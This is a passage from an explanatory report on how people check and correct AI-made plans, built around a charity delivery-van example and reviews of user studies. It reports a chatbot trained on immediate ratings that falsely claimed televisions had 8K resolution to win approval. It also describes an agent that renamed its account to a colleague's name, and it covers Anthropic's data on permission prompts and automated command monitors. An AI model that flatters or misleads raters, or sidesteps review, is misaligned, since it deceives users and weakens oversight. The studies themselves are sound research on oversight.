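For rare faults, about 3/*e* error-free tests are needed for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most *e*. Roy and Huang prove a similar bound for their program. If *P* random tests produce no error, then with confidence 1 − δ the learned rule is wrong in at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/*P* of situations. For a 5% error rate and 95% confidence, this gives 60 tests. The exact formula gives 59, and the difference arises because the bound uses a simpler approximation.

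Fifty-nine clean previews make it unlikely that the encoding contains a misreading that shows on at least one day in 20, but this doesn't mean the encoding is 95% likely to be right. That probability also depends on how good the translation was before the previews. Suppose the encoding had a 20% chance of containing a misreading that shows on one day in 20, and an 80% chance of being correct. Ten clean previews would lower the chance of a misreading from 20% to 13%, and 59 would lower it to about 1%.

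The calculation assumes that the previews are a random sample of the situations that will occur. Sixty previews of ordinary autumn days reveal very little about the week before Christmas. The choice of situations also mattered in Roy and Huang's experiments, where random tests in simulated worlds missed most of the wrong rules, but 60 tests made of arbitrary sequences of events exposed all 44.

In the simulated worlds, 300 tests exposed all 15 wrong rules in the rooms with a locked door, but only 6 of 105 in an office and none of 15 in the taxi world. The errors they missed showed up in at most one random run in 500, so by the formula even the most visible would take about 1,500 tests to find. These exact figures won't apply to a delivery round, because people don't plan their days by acting at random, but a long series of similar days can miss errors in the same way.

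The calculation also assumes that the viewer notices every visible fault. If the viewer notices only a share *h* of them, the chance of missing the misreading becomes (1 − *eh*)ⁿ. For a fault that shows on one day in 20 and a viewer who notices it half the time, the number of previews needed rises from 59 to 119. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats each preview as an independent chance to notice the fault, whereas a volunteer who never looks at the return time will miss the late finish in every preview.

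No user is going to watch 119 parcel rounds, so it is better for the software to simulate many days and show only the extremes. It could plan a route for every day of last year's real orders and report the latest return, the longest detour and the longest time any parcel spent in the van. With the deadline missing, the volunteer might see "Latest return: 6:10 p.m. on 19 December" and recognise the problem at once. The software has to rank days by ordinary quantities such as times and distances, because ranking them by how close they come to breaking an encoded rule would again overlook the missing deadline. The formula doesn't apply to days chosen in this way, but a single extreme day can reveal more than dozens of random ones. A problem that affects none of the ranked quantities would stay hidden.

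### From the approved plan to the real one

A user may approve a good plan and then get a different one. A language model can write a new plan each time it receives the same request, as some of Schroder and colleagues' participants discovered. The plan can also change after a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that conventional software can safely repeat a failed request by attaching a key that lets the receiver recognise the duplicate. An AI agent's language model writes the request afresh, so the content may change and a key based on the original may not match. If an agent books a courier for the volunteer, gets no confirmation and tries again in different words, the charity could end up with two couriers.

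StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict way to tie execution to the preview. Auriga is software that lets a general-purpose AI model control robot arms. In the tests, the model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A movement goes through these steps:

1. The model describes a whole sequence, such as approaching a cup, gripping it, lifting it, carrying it and letting go.
2. Auriga computes the robot's complete motion. If it can't compute some part of the motion, the robot doesn't move at all.
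3. Auriga draws the path of the gripper on the camera image, with the time each part will take and warnings about tight clearances.
4. The model accepts the motion or changes it. After the model accepts, the robot repeats exactly the previewed motion, with no new planning.
5. After each movement, Auriga measures where the gripper is. If the gripper is more than 10 millimetres or about 9 degrees off, which are the default limits, the robot stops and holds its position. The model then receives a report of which movement missed, by how much, and which parts have not run.

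This rule guarantees which motion the robot will attempt, but StellarEdge AI notes that it does not fix "how the world will respond." An object can slip out of the gripper even when the arm follows its path perfectly. In one recorded task, a block slipped onto the table during a transfer, and the software still reported the motion as completed. To catch such problems, the model can add checkpoints where the robot pauses and the model gets a new picture.

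The automatic stop can also come too late, because Auriga compares positions at the end of each movement, when the arm may already have disturbed something. In another task, the robot's wrist hit the flap of a box and pushed the box across the table, and the arm stopped 8.2 centimetres from its target height. The preview was unlikely to predict this, because the motion planner doesn't model contact, and the clearance warnings cover only the arms, the objects they hold and any obstacles that the model has declared.

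Above all, a simulated plan can't show that the motion is the one the user wanted. If the model misread the request, the robot would carry out the wrong plan exactly as previewed. In Auriga, GPT-6 Astra, rather than a person, reviews the preview and can object, but it can skip the review to save time.

The preview seems to help the model. GPT-6 Astra completed 42 of 50 test cases with the preview and 36 without it. Without the preview, the robot made an average of 4.3 unreviewed motions per task, about one of which carried a clearance risk that the preview would have reported. The six-case difference could be partly due to chance, and it doesn't show whether a person would spot the same risks. The simulator also paused during each review, whereas in a real kitchen someone could move the cup while the user is still watching the preview.

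StellarEdge AI also measured how often sensible plans fail in execution. In 210 simulated episodes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 76% of the time when it could move objects directly, without the robot's arms. When it had to use the arms through a standard interface, it succeeded 23% of the time. It usually chose the right object and destination, but the gripper would miss by a few millimetres or hit the rim of a container. Auriga raised the success rate to 59%. The runs with the standard interface used a lower reasoning setting, which may account for part of the difference. Because every run was simulated, the figures don't include any further losses from moving to a physical robot.

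The van software could use a similar rule. It would send the driver the exact list of stops the volunteer approved, and ask for a new approval if someone added a parcel. It would also compare the van's progress with the schedule and warn someone if the delay passed a limit, which should depend on the margin in the plan. If the van is due back 10 minutes before the deadline, a warning when the van is 15 minutes behind would come too late.

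A warning helps only if someone acts on it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of which were answering benchmark questions. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. Another language model, Claude, annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice a problem in time and recover.

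In one run the paper describes, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A preview with the step "Ask Alex Turner for the location" would have looked fine, and returning the agent's memory to an earlier point wouldn't have restored the account's name. For actions that affect other people or outside systems, the user therefore needs a way to stop the plan while it is running, and preferably a pause before each step that is hard to undo.

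### Judging an outcome before it happens

To approve a preview, the user has to predict whether they will be happy with the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies how such predictions go wrong when people rely on information from an AI system. It examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce answers that get high ratings. People usually give these ratings right after a conversation, before they know how the advice will turn out.

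A person who rates advice before seeing its outcome has to imagine the possible outcomes and judge how likely each one is. The model's answer influences those judgments, so it can get a better rating by making the user too optimistic, even if the outcome is no better. Liang and colleagues propose "hindsight simulation", in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. The same AI model can even produce the simulation, provided that the simulation doesn't depend on what the model told the user. A misleading answer then can't make the simulated outcome look better.

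In a test of the idea, 200 people recruited online each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the features of the three products on offer. They questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with simulated hindsight.

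| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The value in the last row is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the value increases as its price gets closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

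Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, although one led to much worse decisions. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, users' first ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their decisions. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a plan is good, and their approval of a preview probably is too.

The results in the other column, for the chatbot trained with hindsight, are more encouraging. Its ratings hardly changed once people learned the outcome, and its users' first ratings did correlate with the value of their decisions. In the example Liang and colleagues give, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claims that two televisions have 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly says that none do. People seem able to judge a simple outcome in advance if the information they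 get is accurate. For planners, this suggests that wrongly ticking a constraint such as "Finish by five" is more dangerous than users' limited ability to imagine the outcome.

The study by Liang and colleagues used a single clear requirement, which a product either met or didn't. Participants read about the outcome in a session of about five minutes, and none had to use a television that didn't meet their requirement. Real plans have effects that are harder to imagine. A day with 14 stops and a return at 4:55 may look fine to the volunteer in a preview, but the driver may find that it leaves no time for lunch. The study also tested a shopping assistant rather than a planner, and another language model playing the customer provided the ratings used to train both chatbots.

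Their requirement that the simulated outcome be independent of the model's answer is still useful for previews. The van software could give a separate model the finished schedule, but not the request or the encoding, and have it describe the day from the driver's point of view. Reading "No break between noon and 4:55" might prompt the volunteer to add a rule about lunch. This suggestion is untested, and the description could itself contain mistakes.

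For a plan that repeats, a trial run is more reliable. The volunteer could use the new software for one quiet afternoon and then ask the driver and the recipients how it went. Three of the professionals in Lee's study imagined a system that would save their plans, collect feedback on the results and reuse both. The feedback shouldn't come too early, since a rating given at five on Friday can't reflect Monday's complaint about thawed food. Liang and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that an evaluator's preferences get closer to the user's real interests as the evaluator sees more of what follows. Some plans can't have a trial run. One task in Lee's first study was planning a wedding, and a couple can't try out the day and then correct the schedule.

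## Questioning, correcting and replanning

A user who notices something odd in a preview doesn't yet know what is wrong. In the van's pre-Christmas plan, the driver collects parcel B from Station Road while parcel A is still on board. The software may have encoded the parcel rule incorrectly, or encoded it correctly and then produced a plan that breaks it. The volunteer has to locate the problem and ask about it to find out which, then correct the rule or the plan, get a new plan and check that one too.

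### "Why this and not that?"

People tend to question a plan by comparing it with something else. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), where 15 people from outside the field watched animations of three plans and wrote down their questions. Of the 168 questions, 151 were contrastive, meaning they had the form "Why A rather than B?", though the researchers often had to supply B. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan at all, which the researchers took to mean "rather than leaving it out". Another 24 were about order or timing.

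A planner can answer such a question by trying out the alternative. Suppose the driving times for the van's first four stops are 10, 5, 15 and 10 minutes, or 40 in total:

1. The volunteer asks, "Why does the van collect B before delivering A, and not afterwards?"
2. The software turns the alternative into a constraint, ¬collect_B U deliver_A.
3. It adds this constraint to a copy of the planning problem.
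4. The planner solves the copy. The van now goes to Mill Lane, the hospital, Station Road and the school, which takes 10 + 15 + 15 + 12 = 52 minutes.
5. The software compares the plans and replies, "The van can deliver A first. That adds 12 minutes."

This reply shows that the volunteer thinks of the order as a rule, but the software has treated it as a matter of convenience that makes a 12-minute difference. If the rule had been encoded correctly, the planner could not have produced the first plan.

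An encoding that is too strict gives the opposite result. If the volunteer asks why the van takes a long detour instead of the toll road, the software tries to make a plan that uses the toll road. If the rule is encoded as "avoid it if you can", the software should find a plan and report the drawbacks of the change. If it finds no plan because the rule is encoded as "never use it", the volunteer learns that the software has turned a preference into a ban.

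When Krarup and colleagues' system finds no plan, it reports only that, so the user has to guess which rule is responsible. The planner may instead have run out of time. Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, give the example of a robot that reaches a shelf by an unexpected route. Their software searches again and reports that it would have found the expected route with 30 seconds of computing instead of 10, so nobody needs to correct a rule.

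Sometimes the alternative a user suggests is impossible. In another of Brandão and colleagues' examples, the suggested path makes the robot bump into an object behind it. The software finds the nearest workable path, asks whether the user meant that one, and compares it with the original. For the van, the software could change "Why not deliver to the school at eight?" to a question about half past eight, when the school opens.

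### Finding the cause of a difference

A reply such as "that adds 12 minutes" doesn't show where the extra minutes come from. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) examines how people explain such differences. In one of its problems, a driver takes cereals to a grocer and meat to a butcher. The drive takes 10 minutes from the depot to the grocer, 15 from the grocer to the butcher, and 20 from the depot to the butcher. The meat spoils if it is unrefrigerated for more than 21 minutes.

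A refrigerated truck visits the grocer first and drives for 25 minutes. An unrefrigerated one has to visit the butcher first and drives for 35. "It takes a longer route" describes the difference, while "the meat would spoil" gives its cause. Software can test a suspected cause by removing it from the problem and solving both versions again:

share explained = 1 − (difference after removal ÷ difference before)

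Without the spoilage limit, both trucks drive for 25 minutes, so the limit explains 1 − 0/10 = 100% of the difference. The problem also has a weight limit on the road to the butcher, but both trucks are light enough to use that road. Removing the weight limit leaves the difference at 10 minutes, so the weight limit explains 0% of it.

In the study, 20 people each explained eight such differences. Of their 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described what differed. The causes weren't always right. The researchers identified 265 reasons in the explanations, of which 159 fully accounted for the difference, 58 partly did and 48 didn't at all. In a satellite problem, for instance, many people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing something else.

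Users may therefore blame and change a rule that was correct. A companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), automates the search for causes and notes that the explanations can reveal hidden preferences in the model. If the software explains a detour by a weight limit the volunteer has never heard of, that limit is a good place to look for a mistake.

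### Which wishes exclude which others

Some wishes are possible separately but not together. Researchers call these relationships plan-property dependencies, and describe them with minimal conflicts. A minimal conflict is a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, although dropping any one of them makes a plan possible. On a busy day, the van might have two:

- one parcel at a time, back by five, avoid the toll road
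- back by five, deliver to the clinic after 4:45

To get a plan, the volunteer has to drop at least one wish from each conflict. Giving up "back by five" resolves both conflicts. To keep it, the volunteer must give up the clinic's delivery time and also either the parcel rule or the toll-road preference.

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this kind of information helps lay people. Participants chose which wishes a plan had to satisfy, saw the result and tried again, for up to 30 minutes. Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and a higher total earned a larger bonus. Half of the participants could also ask why a plan failed to satisfy a wish. In the van example, an answer would be "Because then the van could not both carry one parcel at a time and be back by five."

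| Task (100 participants each) | Minimal conflicts | Effect of being able to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A family's afternoon | 25 | Significantly better plans throughout |
| Parcel deliveries with limited fuel | 37 | Significantly better plans from 15 minutes onwards |
| A Mars rover's work | 102 | No significant difference overall |

The results are encouraging but probably overstate how much the explanations helped. Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could ask questions but never did, which may have left that group more diligent than the group that couldn't ask. Many people also took part in more than one task, so the three results aren't independent.

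The software had encoded every wish correctly, so the study doesn't show whether such answers help users find a misread constraint, though they sometimes should. For example, if the deadline is missing from the encoding, neither of the van's conflicts exists, and the software will report that the van can avoid the toll road without giving up anything else. That report would surprise a volunteer who knows how long the detour takes.

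Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, replaced the fixed questions with a chatbot. In a harder version of the family task, 66 lay people used the chatbot and 65 used fixed questions and answers. The chatbot group rated the explanations significantly more helpful, but their plans did not score significantly higher, averaging 20.8 out of 27 points compared with 20.5 for the other group.

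In a pilot study, lay users had struggled to think of questions, so the chatbot suggested some. Participants took 62% of their questions from these suggestions. Like a read-back, the suggestions can't point to a deadline that the software has lost. The chatbot can also misunderstand a question, as it did in 9 of the 100 that Fouilhé and colleagues checked by hand. It therefore restates the question as it understood it before giving an answer that requires a calculation.

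### Searching many days for a pattern

Once the volunteer suspects that the parcel rule is wrong, they may want to know whether the van breaks it on other days. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool for this kind of search. The tool searches recordings of an agent, in this case a program that has learned to drive a simulated car on a motorway. The user describes a scene with drop-down menus, for example "starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, stays behind a car throughout". The tool turns these choices into a formula in a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces, then finds and plays the clips that match.

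Amitai and colleagues chose menus because free-text requests in pilot studies were too ambiguous to search for. One such request, about an agent in a frog game, was "The Frog can jump longer". A van version could search a year of simulated days for violations of the volunteer's rule, which are scenes that start with parcel A on board, keep it on board throughout and end with the collection of parcel B.

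Forty lay people tried the tool, and the analysis included 38 of them. After about ten minutes of training, they matched searches with clips or with descriptions in six multiple-choice questions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the questions, and the group did better than guessing on all six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. Ignoring the middle condition would matter for the van, because the parcel rule is about what happens between a collection and a delivery.

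The evidence that searching helps people find faults comes from 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI. They had to work out which situation made a car start driving into other cars. Four of the eight who could search gave the exact answer, compared with one of the five who watched clips chosen by an algorithm. The groups are too small for this result to be conclusive, and lay users might do worse.

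An empty search result is also weak evidence that a plan is safe, because the tool finds only what the recordings contain and its menus offer only the conditions an expert has defined.

### Correcting the plan or correcting the rule

Changing the plan itself is often the quickest repair. The volunteer can correct today's plan by dragging the hospital delivery ahead of the collection from Station Road. But the encoding still requires only that each parcel arrive eventually, so tomorrow's plan may have the same fault. SHRIMP lets users edit the steps of a plan, whereas U-Define lets them delete a wrong rule and retype it.

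| What the volunteer sees | Repair for today | Repair that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The van collects B with A on board | Move the hospital delivery | Correct the parcel rule |
| The van gets back at 5:35 | Leave one parcel until tomorrow | Restore the deadline |
| The route uses the toll road | Choose another road | Mark the toll on the software's map |
| The hospital's receptionist is leaving early today | Make the hospital the first stop | None needed |

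In the last row, a lasting repair would wrongly send the van to the hospital first every day. The edit alone doesn't show which kind of repair the volunteer wants, so the software should ask, "Just today, or every day?"

Even when an edit applies "every day", it could express several different rules. Moving the hospital delivery earlier could mean "carry one parcel at a time", "go to the hospital before Station Road" or "deliver hospital parcels early". The software can tell these apart by showing the volunteer a distinguishing example, such as a day with no hospital delivery on which the van carries two parcels at once. If the volunteer rejects that day because of the two parcels, they meant the one-parcel rule.

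People may not volunteer the reason for an edit. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants sent a language model 178 written messages to repair faulty plans. They told it what to do in 169 of them, as in "split this node", and described what was wrong in only nine. Someone who writes "deliver to the hospital first" corrects the plan without stating the rule behind the correction.

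### Changing one part or redoing the whole

He and colleagues studied plans in which several AI agents carry out steps to answer a question, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. Users could write an instruction for the whole plan or for selected steps, edit steps by hand, or have a language model merge or split steps.

The 13 participants worked at an industrial research lab and all used language models at least daily, so they were not typical users. With the simpler of two versions of the tool, they rated hand edits as matching their intentions better than instructions for the whole plan (6.4 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale), but they also found hand edits more effort. Some compared redoing the whole plan to rolling dice. Most participants mixed the methods, making a broad change in words and then fixing details by hand, but having more ways to edit did not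 improve their plans.

A second set of results involved no human users. He and colleagues broke 200 good plans in various ways to create 1,150 faulty ones, and generated an instruction describing the right repair for each. GPT-4o, now an old model, then revised the plans. For arithmetic problems, the researchers ran the revised plans to see whether they gave the right answer:

| Repair | Redo the whole plan | Redo one part, seeing only that part | Redo one part, seeing the whole plan |
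|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |
| Average over five kinds of repair | 84% | 55% | 66% |

Redoing only the selected part of a plan worked well when the repair stayed within one step, but badly when other steps had to accommodate it. The comparison with redoing the whole plan isn't quite even, because the whole-plan instructions named the steps to change, while the others only referred to the selection. Real users would also give vaguer instructions, and some would ask for the wrong repair.

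Redoing the whole plan can also change steps that nobody asked to change. Depending on the repair, the model left 97% to 100% of the other steps as they were. At 97%, a van round with 40 stops would contain about one such change, and the volunteer would have no reason to look for it.

### What a correction must not undo

Suppose the original plan had the van returning at 4:50. Delivering parcel A first adds 12 minutes, so the corrected plan satisfies the parcel rule but misses the 5:00 deadline by two minutes. A volunteer who checks only the stop they moved will not notice that the correction broke another constraint.

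To prevent this, the software should keep every constraint the user has confirmed and recheck them all after each change, including changes made by hand. On Fouilhé and colleagues' platform, users can lock a wish so that every later plan has to satisfy it. A system that instead re-encodes the whole conversation after each message may lose a rule it had previously encoded correctly. The software could also save the example plans the user has accepted or rejected and check each corrected rule against them. If a corrected rule now allows a day the volunteer rejected last week, the correction has gone wrong. This check would take little effort, though none of these studies has tried it.

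The user also needs to see what changed after each revision. He and colleagues' tool posts a short summary of changes, such as added or removed steps. For the van, the consequences matter more than the number of changes, so a summary might read "Hospital moved from third stop to second. Back at 5:02 instead of 4:50. No other stops changed." He and colleagues suggest showing such effects before applying an edit, so that the user can refuse it.

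If no plan satisfies all the constraints, the software must report this instead of quietly dropping one. The message should name the conflict and the ways to resolve it: "The van can't carry one parcel at a time, avoid the toll road and be back by five. Which of these could change?" It also helps to show how far the request is from being feasible. When Brandão and colleagues' robot cannot grasp a tap, the software reports that the task would be possible without the speed limit and with the target 15 centimetres away. A volunteer may move the deadline on learning that the van would be two minutes late, but will probably look for a second driver if it would be an hour late.

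### How often to stop and ask

Every check takes the user's attention, and asking users to check more often can make each check worse. The best figures come from software development, where AI agents ask for permission before they run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests were bad.

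Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, but these caveats are unlikely to fully explain such a low refusal rate.

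Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent even more freedom.

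Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. Some of them may have changed their minds rather than found a fault, but the figure does suggest that people engage more with a request that comes up rarely and concerns the whole task. He et al. saw attention fade even with plans, as tired participants began to accept plausible results that they would have checked earlier in the session.

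Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so software can take over much of the routine reviewing. The check works well because a command such as deleting a database looks dangerous whatever the user asked for. A similar check would not catch a missing deadline, because nothing about a van returning at 5:35 looks dangerous.

For the van, this is a reason not to ask the volunteer to approve each of 40 stops. The software could ask for approval of the rules once, when they are new or have changed, and of the plan once a day. During the round, it would interrupt only for a serious delay or a step that is hard to undo. On most days, the volunteer would then only have to approve the plan.

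## How to test whether users notice a misread constraint

Asking the van volunteer to approve one plan a day is a safeguard only if they notice when the plan is wrong. The most direct way to measure this is to plant misread constraints, known as seeded errors, and count how many people catch them.

### Running a seeded-error study

1. Fix what each participant wants before they see any plan. Either assign the constraints or have participants write down their own.
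2. Encode the constraints correctly, then make a copy of the encoding with one misreading of a known kind.
3. Generate a plan from each encoding, and check that the plan from the faulty copy really breaks the constraint.
4. Show each participant a mixture of sound and faulty plans in random order, without revealing which are which.
5. For each plan, record whether the participant approves or flags it, what they think is wrong, and how they correct it.

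The participant's written statement records what they meant, which researchers wouldn't have in everyday use. But the statement can leave details unclear. If someone writes just "finish by five", researchers can't tell whether a plan in which the last delivery is at 4:50 and the van returns at 5:10 misreads the deadline. Asking the participant what "finish" means would draw their attention to the deadline. It is safer to seed only misreadings that contradict what the participant wrote, such as a last delivery at 5:40.

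Testers can seed dropped constraints, wrong time orders, wrong objects and wrong strictness. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found other errors that could be seeded when they studied how students and researchers misunderstand linear temporal logic. One common error is to leave out "always", which would turn "stay off the toll road" into "be off the toll road when the day starts". Another is to forget that "until" requires the second event to happen. A van could then obey "collect nothing else until you deliver parcel A" by collecting nothing else and never delivering parcel A.

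Researchers should put the mistake into the encoding, not directly into the plan. If they altered only the plan, the read-back would still show the correct rule, and participants could find the fault by comparing the two, which a real misreading often wouldn't allow. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) did something similar in a study where 214 people reviewed AI-written plans for writing tasks. Each faulty plan had one error, and the accompanying draft followed the plan, including the error.

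Step 3 is necessary because a misreading may not change the plan, for example on a quiet day, and a participant who approves an unchanged plan hasn't overlooked anything. A model checker can test each plan against the correct encoding. In a study of read-backs, the misreading doesn't have to change the plan, because participants judge the rule itself.

Each faulty plan should be paired with a correct plan for the same task. Half of the participants should see the faulty plan and half the correct one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used such pairs to test language models as reviewers. For each of 19 restaurant requests, they prepared one recommendation that met every requirement and another that broke a single requirement. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, each task had its own type of error, so the results can't show which types are hardest to notice.

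Some of the sound plans should look odd. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people work with AI, recommends mixing true but surprising statements with the errors. In a sound delivery plan, for example, a van might visit the same street twice because it has to deliver one parcel before collecting the next. A participant who flags everything unusual will wrongly flag this plan.

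Neutral instructions such as "approve this plan or send it back" are better than "find the mistake", which would make participants more alert than a volunteer glancing at tomorrow's round. Anyone sitting with the participant should not know which plans are faulty. Researchers can explain afterwards that they put the errors in deliberately.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose the encoding has lost the deadline and the van gets back at 5:40. A participant might respond in several ways:

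| What the participant does | Flags the plan | Names the right constraint | Repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the plan | No | No | No |
| Rejects it because "there are too many stops on Mill Lane" | Yes | No | No |
| Rejects it because the van is late, and moves one parcel to tomorrow | Yes | Yes | Only for today |
| Rejects it because the van is late, and adds the rule "back by five" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the software encodes the new rule correctly |

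Recording users' reasons matters because people can reject a faulty plan for an unrelated reason, as some students who tried EUDebug did with a faulty rule. Chen and colleagues therefore counted "right-reason hits", in which the reviewer names the requirement that the recommendation actually breaks. To score free-text answers reliably, two people who don't know which plans are faulty can code the answers separately and compare their codes. Greenman and colleagues revised their labels over eight rounds before a final test, in which two coders agreed almost perfectly.

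A participant may also reject a plan that meets their written constraints because it reminds them of the frozen food, which they forgot to mention. This is a false alarm when judged against what they wrote, but the preview helped them notice the omission. Researchers should count such cases separately.

### Why ratings can't replace detection

As with the questionnaires in the VeriPlan and U-Define studies, high ratings of trust, transparency or satisfaction are compatible with many missed faults.

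In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured both how people rated an AI's explanations and how well they caught its errors. Participants judged from photographs whether plates of food contained more than a given share of fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its advice by showing similar plates for half of the photographs and by listing the ingredients it had recognised for the rest. People caught the AI's errors better with the similar plates but trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, so a designer who relied on ratings would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors.

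Later studies of plans and rules also found that what people preferred did not always match what helped them most. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the prompt that left the fewest errors unnoticed was not the one people rated most helpful. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found that people preferred reading rules as English text but did not judge them significantly more accurately in that form.

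A trust question can still work as a detection test if researchers score the answers against the quality of the plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked people whether they trusted a plan to give a correct outcome, and counted an answer as correct if the person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. This is much more informative than an average trust rating, but a single accuracy score can hide an important difference between interfaces.

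### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose researchers compare two interfaces, and users of each judge 20 faulty plans and 20 sound ones.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans flagged | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Sound plans flagged | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct judgements | 26 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 0.78 |
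| Response bias (c) | 0.77 | −0.14 |

Users of Interface B catch more faults but also reject four times as many sound plans, and overall accuracy is 65% for both interfaces. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separately measures how well people can tell faulty plans from sound ones and how readily they flag a plan, which accuracy combines. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this method to people who supervise AI.

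In the simplest version of the theory, every plan arouses some degree of suspicion. Faulty plans arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. A user flags a plan when their suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and response bias is the distance of the threshold from the point halfway between them:

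d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, −0.253 for 40%, −1.282 for 10% and 0.524 for 70%. The calculations are then:

- For A, d′ = −0.253 + 1.282 ≈ 1.03 and c = −½ × (−0.253 − 1.282) ≈ 0.77.
- For B, d′ = 0.524 + 0.253 ≈ 0.78 and c = −½ × (0.524 − 0.253) ≈ −0.14.

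A sensitivity of 0 would mean that users flag sound plans as often as faulty ones. Bias is positive when users are reluctant to flag plans and negative when they flag them readily. Users of interface B therefore catch more faults because they are more suspicious, even though they are worse than users of A at telling faulty plans from sound ones.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment where 290 people decided whether a set of words contained a given theme, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. The recommendations made people more inclined to say that the theme was present, but accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups.

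Scoring only hits would be worse than scoring accuracy, since a user who rejects every plan has a perfect hit rate. All five language models that Chen and colleagues tested as reviewers had hit rates of at least 99%. But one also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with a detailed account of the checks supposedly done.

Sensitivity has no finite value when a participant flags all the faulty plans they see or none of the sound ones, because z is infinite at 100% and at 0%. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of plans flagged and 1 to the number of plans shown before calculating each rate. A participant who flags four of four faulty plans then gets a hit rate of 4.5 ÷ 5 = 90%. If they also flag none of four sound plans, their false alarm rate is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 10%, and their sensitivity is 2.56.

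### When faulty plans are rare

Half of the plans in this example are faulty, but the share may be far lower in everyday use. Suppose it is 5% and the hit and false alarm rates stay the same. Then 1,000 plans would include 50 faulty ones and 950 sound ones.

| Out of 1,000 plans | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans flagged | 20 | 35 |
| Faulty plans missed | 30 | 15 |
| Sound plans flagged | 95 | 380 |
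| Chance that a flagged plan is faulty | 20 ÷ 115 ≈ 17% | 35 ÷ 415 ≈ 8% |

Most flags are false alarms with either interface. A volunteer using B would send back about two plans in five, usually by mistake, and might soon stop bothering.

Which interface is better depends on how much time each kind of mistake wastes. B prevents 15 misses but causes 285 extra false alarms, or 19 for each miss prevented. If a late van loses the charity an hour and a false alarm takes the volunteer three minutes, a miss wastes as much time as 20 false alarms, and B is very slightly better. If a false alarm takes ten minutes, A is clearly better.

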